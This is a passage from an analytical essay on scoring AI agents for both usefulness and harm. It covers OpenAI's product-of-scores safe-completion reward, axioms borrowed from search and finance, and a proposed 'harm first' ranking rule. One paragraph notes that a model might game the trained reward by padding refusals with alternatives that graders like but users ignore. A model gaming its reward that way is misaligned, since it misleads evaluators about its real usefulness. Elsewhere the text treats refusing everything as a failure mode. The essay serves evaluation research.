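Developers can also use a combined score as a reward in training, and then the rule affects how the model behaves as well as how it ranks. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to either comply or refuse, depending mainly on whether the request seemed malicious. The newer method scores the answer instead:

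reward = helpfulness × safety

Safety and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can be direct, such as answering the question, or indirect, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The table uses invented scores to compare the product of the two scores with their average.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
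|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Full answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under the average, a severe violation scores almost as high as a bare refusal. Under the product, a severe violation scores zero, but a bare refusal scores little more, so a model that could only comply or refuse would still do better to comply and risk a violation. A full answer with just a one-in-five chance of being judged perfectly safe would have an expected score of 0.2. If refusals also get credit for offering useful alternatives, complying is the better choice only when the chance of being judged perfectly safe is above 60%. The product therefore works better than CuP's gate mainly because it can reward a good refusal.

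Multiplying the scores still lets helpfulness offset some harm. If the grader gave the useful alternatives 0.4 for helpfulness instead of 0.6, the borderline violation would score higher than they would.

OpenAI had used a different combination before. According to The Decoder, its rule-based rewards gave each answer a linear score for following safety rules and added that to a separate reward for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also cite Safe-RLHF, which sets a limit on harm. Methods of that kind raise the weight on harm while the average harm score is above the limit and lower it when the average is below, so the weight is adjusted during training to meet a limit the developer chose.

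To test the product, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the older version's. They found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older version's in 30%. When asked which answer better balanced helpfulness and safety overall, they also tended to choose the new version's. Answering that question also requires combining the two, and each reviewer applied their own weights.

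The improvement from the older o3 to GPT-5 was larger. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may explain only part of the improvement. In the controlled comparison, the new version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

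For evaluation, they reported two separate figures instead of the product: the share of safe answers and the average helpfulness of those safe answers on a scale from 1 to 4. The helpfulness average can rise when a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a model answers eight requests perfectly and flatly refuses two, for an average of 3.4. If it gives unsafe answers to those two instead, they are excluded and the average rises to 4. Here the share of safe answers also held steady or rose, so this effect doesn't explain the result, but a reader who saw only the helpfulness average couldn't rule it out.

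Separate measurement matters more after training than before it, because training can raise the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. A model might learn to pad its refusals with alternatives that a grader likes and users ignore. Reviewers who apply their own idea of safety can catch some of this. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for their reliability scores could create a false sense of security.

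### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that readers will use one anyway. If an evaluator publishes completion and harm rates separately, many people will sort the table by completion. A combined score at least brings harm into the comparison. If the evaluator announces the weight given to harm before testing, critics can also object to a specific figure, and developers can't choose the rule that favours their own agents.

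Choosing between agents implies a weight for harm, even if no one names it. An airline that picks Agent A over Agent B on these figures is acting as if 1.9 completions outweigh one harmful run. The airline might choose differently if it stated this openly.

However, no single weight for harm suits every use. An agent that orders coffee and one that manages medical records could have the same counts, but their operators should probably weight harm differently. Readers also can't recover the separate counts from a combined score. If each harmful run subtracts five completions, Agent A scores 0.750, the same as an agent that completed 750 runs and harmed nobody, even though the two need quite different improvements.

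It is better to publish separate counts, because anyone can calculate every score in the table of rules from the number of completed runs, harmful runs and runs that were both. But a company deciding whether to approve an agent still needs a rule, and for serious harms a cap is easier to defend than a weight. The company can explain why it won't accept more than one lost record in 1,000 runs without having to say how many flight bookings a lost record is worth.

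## Requirements a harm-aware metric should meet

Before any testing, an evaluator can write down requirements for how a score should behave and check the formula against them. This can catch some faults, such as a gate that treats a refusal like a harmful run. Search researchers call such requirements axioms. Their axioms concern usefulness, but several also work for harm after small changes.

### Axioms from search

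*Seven Numeric Properties of Effectiveness Metrics* (Moffat, 2013) describes seven properties that a ranking score may have. The table shows which of them hold for NDCG and for rank-biased precision (RBP), which weights each item by the probability that a reader reaches it, assuming a fixed chance of continuing after each item.

| Property | What it requires | NDCG | RBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Scores stay within fixed limits, usually 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
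| Monotonic | Scoring one more item at the end of the list never lowers the score | No | Yes |
| Convergent | Replacing an item with a more relevant one from outside the list raises the score | Yes | Yes |
| Top-weighted | Moving a more relevant item above a less relevant one raises the score | Yes | Yes |
| Localized | The evaluator has to judge only the items in the list | No | Yes |
| Complete | The score exists even when there are no relevant items | No | Yes |
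| Realizable | A perfect score is possible whenever there is a relevant item | Yes | No |

No score can have all seven properties. Suppose two relevant items exist and an agent returns a list containing only one of them. If the score is realizable, this list gets the maximum. Adding an irrelevant item can't lower a monotonic score, so the longer list gets the maximum too. If the score is also convergent, replacing the irrelevant item with the second relevant one must raise the score above the maximum.

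Monotonicity is undesirable in a harm-aware metric, because it means adding a dangerous item to the end of a list can't lower the score. Completeness matters more for harm than in ordinary search. sNDCG isn't complete, so it can't reward an agent for abstaining when every useful candidate is unsafe. Moffat notes in passing that when nothing relevant exists, arguably only an empty list deserves full marks.

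Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, list ten constraints for a metric, five about relevance and five about covering different aspects of a request. One of them, Confidence, requires that adding an irrelevant item lower the score. None of the six standard metrics they checked, including NDCG and RBP, meets it. Their own metric, which lowers the score to reflect the reader's effort in inspecting each item, meets all ten. Amigó, Mizzaro and Spina (2022), in *Ranking Interruptus*, studied systems that cut their lists short and again found that the standard metrics don't reward stopping at the right place.

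Confidence contradicts monotonicity, but the two were proposed for different situations. Moffat was considering an evaluator who judges further down the same list and wants the first score to be a lower bound, while Amigó and colleagues were considering a system that chooses to show more items. An agent that adds a recalled heater to its shortlist is in the second situation. If adding a useless item should lower the score there, adding a dangerous one certainly should.

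Some comparisons come out the same under any sensible metric. *How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?* (Moffat and Mackenzie, 2023) uses two rules to find them. One ranked list is at least as good as another if it is at least as relevant at every rank, or if moving the first list's relevant items down produces the other. For lists of three items, each relevant or not, the rules together settle all but one of the 28 possible pairs. The exception is a list with only the top item relevant against a list with only the items at ranks 2 and 3 relevant.

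The same rules apply in reverse to harm, and they again leave some comparisons unsettled. One harmful item at rank 1 has a weight of 1 under any of the usual discounts. Harmful items at ranks 2 and 3 have a total weight of 1.13 with logarithmic weights but 0.75 for a reader with a patience of 0.5. The choice of reader model therefore determines which list counts as more harmful. Agents A and B pose a similar problem, since B has 3 severe harms to A's 1 but only 4 harms in total to A's 30.

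Moffat and Mackenzie suggest that researchers pick one metric, state their reasons, and report how often the result would hold across all other reasonable metrics. This would suit agent evaluations well because readers would get one score and a measure of how much the result depends on the choice of metric, instead of a page of competing scores.

### The dispute over averages

It may also be invalid to average severity grades, because they form an ordinal scale, on which only the order is meaningful. Temperature in Celsius, by contrast, is an interval scale, because each degree represents the same difference.

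*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) calls a statement meaningful if it stays true under every permissible change of scale. An ordinal scale permits any renumbering that keeps the order, while an interval scale permits only changes like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Conclusions drawn from NDCG can fail this test. Suppose two agents each choose two products from the same candidates. One picks products with grades 2 and 2, and the other picks products with grades 3 and 0.

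| Gain for each grade | DCG of 2, 2 | DCG of 3, 0 | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade itself | 3.26 | 3.00 | 2, 2 |
| 2^grade − 1 | 4.89 | 7.00 | 3, 0 |

Both sets of gains preserve the order of the grades, but they produce different winners. Ferrante and colleagues argue that most popular search metrics are not interval scales, so researchers shouldn't average them or run the usual significance tests. They propose replacing each value with its position among all the values the metric can take, which makes the steps equal. On several TREC collections, this changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The choice of scale therefore affects the conclusions, though this result doesn't establish which set of decisions was right.

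Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that numbers are valid if there is an outside reason for each one. Professors' ranks are ordinal, but a university pays each rank a definite salary, and nobody objects to averaging salaries. In the same way, a search score can stand for how useful a list is to a user. Ferrante and colleagues answered in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) that this misunderstands measurement theory. Giner (2023), in *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, traces the disagreement to two theories, only one of which requires equal steps.

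The two sides disagree less about harm than they seem to. On Moffat's view, an evaluator can average the cost of refunding a customer because it is like a salary. A severity of 7 out of 10 usually has no such justification, so neither side would accept the average as it stands. Spacing the severity levels equally doesn't help much. If a minor harm counts as 1 and a severe one as 2, losing a customer's records counts as only twice as bad as sending a note to the wrong colleague.

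### Axioms from finance

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of financial risk. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, adapt them to robots and add two more. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The original four properties then say:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
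- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Two robots together never need a larger deposit than the two separately.

Value at risk, the loss at the edge of the worst few percent of cases, fails the last requirement. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of doing $100 of damage. At the 5% level, each robot's value at risk is $0, because damage is less likely than 5%. The chance that at least one robot does damage is 7.8%, so the pair's value at risk is $100, more than the sum of the two individual values. Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, is $80 for each robot and about $103 for the pair, which is less than the sum. International banking guidelines switched from value at risk to conditional value at risk in 2014.

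These properties are a weak test for harm. The plain average meets all of them, as Majumdar and Pavone point out, and so does the worst case, so coherence doesn't stop good results from offsetting bad ones. The last property relies on offsetting, since its justification is that one robot can make up for another's failure. That is true of repair bills, but a patient injured by one agent gains nothing when another agent does well. The properties also assume that every cost is in money.

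### Eight requirements

The requirements below apply when agents attempt the same tasks with the same candidates and labels. An output is a whole run or, if the agent returns a list, one item in that list.

1. More harm lowers the score. Swapping a harmless output for an equally useful harmful one makes the score fall. This is a stricter version of Moffat and Mackenzie's first rule, with harm in place of relevance.
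2. More usefulness never lowers the score if harm stays the same. This also follows their first rule.
3. A harmful output scores below no output. Leaving out a harmful item, or declining a run that would have done harm, raises the score. This adapts the Confidence constraint.
4. Prominence makes harm worse. Moving a harmful item above a harmless one lowers the score. This reverses Moffat and Mackenzie's second rule.
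5. Padding doesn't help. Adding tasks that the agent harmlessly declines never raises its score. This is a new proposal. It refers to declined tasks because extra completed tasks might raise the score for a good reason.
6. Refusing everything doesn't win. An agent that declines every task ranks below any agent that does useful work without harm. This is also new.
7. Nothing compensates for severe harm. No gain in usefulness and no reduction in minor harm makes up for one more severe harm. Strict priority is an old idea in economics, and Diaz's leximin applies it to search, but its use here for harm labels is a proposal.
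8. Renumbering severity doesn't change the ranking. The order of the agents stays the same under any severity numbers that keep the grades in order. This applies Ferrante and colleagues' idea of meaningfulness.

Some scores fail the second requirement, even though it sounds obvious. Evaluators sometimes save effort by judging only the items an agent returned and dividing the list's score by the score those items would get in their best order. In Moffat's example, a list of five items with relevant ones at ranks 1 and 3 scores 0.92 on this version of NDCG. If the item at rank 5 becomes relevant too, the score falls to about 0.89. All the metrics in the next two tables meet the requirement, although some do so only because they ignore usefulness.

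### Testing scores for lists

This table tests the list scores on the shopping agent's four candidates: a good heater, a basic heater, a useless desk fan and a recalled heater that would otherwise be as good as the first.

| Score | More harm lowers it | Harm scores below nothing | Prominence counts | Empty list doesn't win | No compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | No | No | No | Yes | No |
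| sNDCG | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| nDCGf (negative gains) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helpful − harmful compatibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Violation ratio | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| S-DCG (harm only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

NDCG stays the same when the recalled heater replaces the good heater. It rises from 0.61 to 1 when the agent adds the recalled heater to a list that contains only the good one, and from 0.39 to 0.61 when the recalled heater moves above the fan.

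sNDCG stays at 0.83 if the agent swaps the fan below the good heater for another useless fan with faulty wiring. It also stays at 0.83 if the agent leaves out the second item, and a list of the fan and the recalled heater scores 0 in either order.

The first four scores all allow compensation, because each prefers the good heater followed by the fire risk to an empty list. (For nDCGf, this assumes the penalty of −3. With a larger one, it takes more good items to outweigh the harmful one.)

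The violation ratio ignores position. Both it and S-DCG give an empty list the same score as a list of two safe heaters, because neither list contains harm. An easy fix is to compare harm by S-DCG first and break ties with a usefulness score.

The condition about fixed labels matters for nDCGf. Suppose an agent returns two useless fans when two safe heaters were available and no candidate was harmful. Its list scores 0. If the second fan later turns out to be a fire risk with a penalty of −3, the score rises to 0.17 because the worst possible list is now worse. An evaluator who corrects the labels should therefore rescore every agent and not compare the new scores with old ones.

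### Testing rules for whole evaluations

The next table shows tests of rules that combine results over all the tasks. "Harm first" means comparing the number of severe harms, then minor harms, then completed runs.

| Rule | More harm lowers it | Harm scores below nothing | Padding doesn't help | Refusing everything doesn't win | No compensation | Renumbering is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
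| Completion rate | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gate per run | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum with severity weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cap of 1%, then completions | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average harm of the worst 1% | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harm first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More harm has no effect on the completion rate. The gate doesn't count harm in runs that failed anyway. The product is 0 for any agent that completes nothing, however much harm it does. Under the cap, Agent B could double its harmful runs from 4 to 8 without lowering its score. Agent A already has 30 harmful runs, so another minor harm wouldn't change the average of its worst ten.

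Declining a harmful run often doesn't raise an agent's score either. The agent loses a completion under the completion rate, and under the gate it scores zero whether it declines or not. If Agent A declined one of its harmful completions, its product would fall from 0.8730 to 0.8729. If Agent B declined all three of its harmful completions, it would stay under the cap, but its score would drop from 0.850 to 0.847. The worst-1% average wouldn't change if Agent A declined a run that caused one of its minor harms. The weighted sum meets this requirement as long as it deducts more for a harmful run than it awards for a completion.

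Padding helps in four of the rules:

- With a penalty of 100 completions per harmful run, Agent A's weighted sum is −2.1. Adding 1,000 tasks that it declines raises this to −1.05.
- An agent that completes 900 of 1,000 runs and does harm in 900 has a product of 0.09. The same padding raises it to 0.25.
- Agent A's harm rate of 3% breaks the cap, but 2,000 declined tasks would bring the rate down to 1%.
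- Doubling the number of tasks turns B's worst ten into a worst twenty. Only four of those runs are harmful, so the average halves.

The worst-1% average is also the only rule that lets a refuser tie for first place, because it ignores usefulness.

The most common failure is compensation, where better results elsewhere offset a severe harm. The completion rate, the gate, the product and a weighted sum with a penalty of 5 all rank Agent A, which caused one severe harm, above Agent C, which caused none. The cap ranks Agent B above C even though B caused three severe harms. If a severe harm counts twice as much as a minor one, the worst-1% average is 0.4 for an agent with two severe harms and 1.1 for an agent with one severe harm and nine minor ones. The agent with more severe harms therefore looks safer.

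Severity weights also cause two rules to fail the renumbering test. Suppose a minor harm offsets 5 completions. B beats A by 0.770 to 0.730 if a severe harm counts as 5 minor ones, but A wins by 0.505 to 0.095 if it counts as 50. The worst-1% average reverses its ranking of A and B when a severe harm counts as more than 4 minor ones. The other rules pass the test, but the completion rate, gate, product and cap pass only because they ignore severity.

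### Conflicts with other things evaluators want

Evaluators usually report harm as a rate so that they can compare tests of different lengths. If the number of runs and the number of harmful runs both double, the rate stays the same. No harm figure can have this property and also resist padding.

1. By the doubling property, two harms in 2,000 tasks are as good as one in 1,000.
2. If padding doesn't help, one harm in 2,000 tasks is no better than one in 1,000.
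3. One harm in 2,000 tasks is therefore no better than two in 2,000, which contradicts the first requirement.

Adding harmless tasks doesn't lower a count of harmful outputs, but a count makes a thoroughly tested agent look worse than a barely tested one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing the tasks before testing and giving every agent the same ones. Counts and rates then rank the agents in the same order. To compare results from different tests, evaluators need to use a rate and check that the mix of tasks is similar.

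Many people would also want a stronger version of the sixth requirement, under which an agent that refuses everything never ranks first. That conflicts with the ban on compensation. If the only rival has completed 999 tasks and caused one severe harm, the refusing agent must rank higher. The stronger version even conflicts with the third requirement, since a rival whose every output is harmful must rank below an agent that produces nothing. Majumdar and Pavone make a similar point about judging by the worst case when they say that a car that must never crash would never leave the garage.

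An evaluation should be able to end without approving any agent. A ranking can't express that result because it always puts some agent first. An evaluator can instead set a minimum completion rate and a limit on severe harm. An agent that refuses too many tasks fails the first test, and one that causes too much severe harm fails the second, so the evaluator approves neither.

Allowing for chance causes a third conflict. Strict priority lets one harmful run decide a comparison, so it is tempting to treat two agents as tied on harm unless the difference is statistically significant. Take three agents with 1,000 runs each:

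| Agent | Harmful runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 500 |
| Y | 4 | 850 |
| Z | 8 | 900 |

The difference in harmful runs between X and Y could easily be chance, so Y beats X on completions. The difference between Y and Z could also be chance, so Z beats Y. But the difference between X's 0 harmful runs and Z's 8 is significant, with a p-value of about 0.008, so X beats Z. Each agent loses to another, so they can't be ranked. Setting fixed bands before the test, such as 0 to 4 harmful runs and 5 to 9, avoids this cycle, but additional harm within a band no longer lowers the score.

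### Strict priority as a single number

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a single number cannot always represent strict priority of one quality over another. If harm and usefulness can both take any value on a continuous scale, no single score can always rank less harm first and use usefulness only to break ties.

If harm is measured on a continuous scale, no single numerical score can always rank less harmful agents higher and also rank equally harmful agents by usefulness. At each level of harm, a useful agent must score higher than a useless one, so the scores at that level span an interval. The intervals for different levels can't overlap, because a less harmful agent must always score higher than a more harmful one. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each level of harm would need a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

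People often take this to mean that strict priority over a continuous quantity is never possible in a single score. The conditions are narrower than that. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, generalizes Debreu's argument and shows what it needs. The criterion that comes first, which here is harm, must itself take a continuum of values. If the evaluator counts harmful runs in whole numbers, usefulness can be continuous and unlimited, and this score still works:

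score = usefulness / (1 + usefulness) − harmful runs

The first term is always below 1, so no amount of usefulness makes up for one harmful run.

For a test with a fixed number of tasks, a weighted sum is enough to give avoiding harm strict priority over completing tasks. With 1,000 tasks, an agent can gain at most 1,000 completions, so a penalty of 1,001 completions per harmful run is large enough. A penalty of 1,000 is too small, because an agent that completed every task and did harm once would tie with one that did nothing.

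To give severe harm priority over minor harm as well, the evaluator can subtract the equivalent of 1,001 completions for a minor harm and 1,001 × 1,001 = 1,002,001 for a severe one.

| Agent | All harms equal | Severe harm first |
|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 500 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| B | −3,154 | −3,006,154 |
| A | −29,130 | −1,030,130 |

These penalties work only for a test of this length, because the penalty has to exceed the number of tasks. With a penalty of 1,001, an agent with 1,500 completions and one harmful run on a 2,000-task test would score 499 and beat the refuser. Scores such as A's −1,030,130 are also almost impossible to interpret without the formula. Publishing the counts and the order in which to compare them gives the same ranking and is much easier to read.

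The impossibility could matter in theory if an evaluator measured harm as a continuous quantity, such as expected exposure. In practice, a finite test produces finitely many results, which can always be assigned numbers that rank them correctly.

### Whether axioms settle anything

One objection is that the requirements just restate the values of whoever wrote them. The ban on compensation is a moral position, and a utilitarian who wants to minimize total harm would reject it. Even the technical lists involve choices. Moffat says the choice of seven properties was subjective, and the conflict between monotonicity and Confidence shows that two reasonable lists can disagree.

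The objection is right, but a formula contains the same choices even when its requirements aren't stated. Someone who adopts a per-run gate has decided, probably without noticing, that declining a task is no better than completing it harmfully. Writing the requirement down lets a critic reject that particular decision. Moffat likewise invites readers to reorder his properties or remove the ones they don't want.

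Some of the eight requirements are also more controversial than others. It's hard to think of a purpose for which more harm should leave a safety score unchanged. The prominence requirement is more debatable, because it makes no sense when a program acts on every item in a list. Strict priority for severe harm is the most debatable, and an evaluator should defend it separately for each kind of harm.

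A more serious limit is that axioms test only the formula. Harm first passes every test in the table, but its scores are only as reliable as the labels. Moffat similarly notes that, in search, none of the seven properties guarantees that a score reflects what users experience. Agreement with other metrics doesn't guarantee it either. Amigó and colleagues report that their metric captures quality criteria that the existing metrics reflect, but if none of those metrics measures harm, a metric that agrees with them may not measure it either.

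### A rule that meets all eight

The eight requirements are compatible as stated. To compare two agents on the same tasks, an evaluator can go through these steps and stop at the first difference:

1. Prefer the agent with fewer severe harmful outputs.
2. Prefer the agent with fewer minor harmful outputs.
3. If the agents return lists, prefer the one whose harmful items have the lower total position weight.
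4. Prefer the agent that is more useful, such as the one with more completed runs.

The first two steps make harm affect the result, rank declining above doing harm, and prevent usefulness from offsetting harm. They use only the order of the severity grades, so renumbering them has no effect. The third step addresses prominence. The fourth rewards usefulness, so a harmless, useful agent ranks above one that refuses everything. Declined tasks add nothing at any step, so padding the evaluation with them doesn't help.

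In the running example, the ranking from best to worst is C, the refuser, A, B. This ranking would not help an airline that needs 80% of its requests completed, because C completes only 50% and the refuser completes none. Only A and B meet that minimum, and A ranks higher because it caused one severe harm while B caused three. If the airline also refuses to accept any severe harm in the test, it should approve neither.

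An evaluator who finds strict priority too strong can drop the seventh requirement and keep the rest. For agents that don't return lists, a weighted total does this:

score = completed runs − 5 × harmful runs

Unlike the weighted sum in the table, it doesn't divide by the number of tasks, so padding doesn't change it. It ranks B first, followed by A, C and the refuser. It treats all harms alike, which is reasonable if they are similar and reversible. Adding severity weights would break the eighth requirement, and the evaluator would then need an outside reason of the kind Moffat asks for, such as the cost of repairing each harm.
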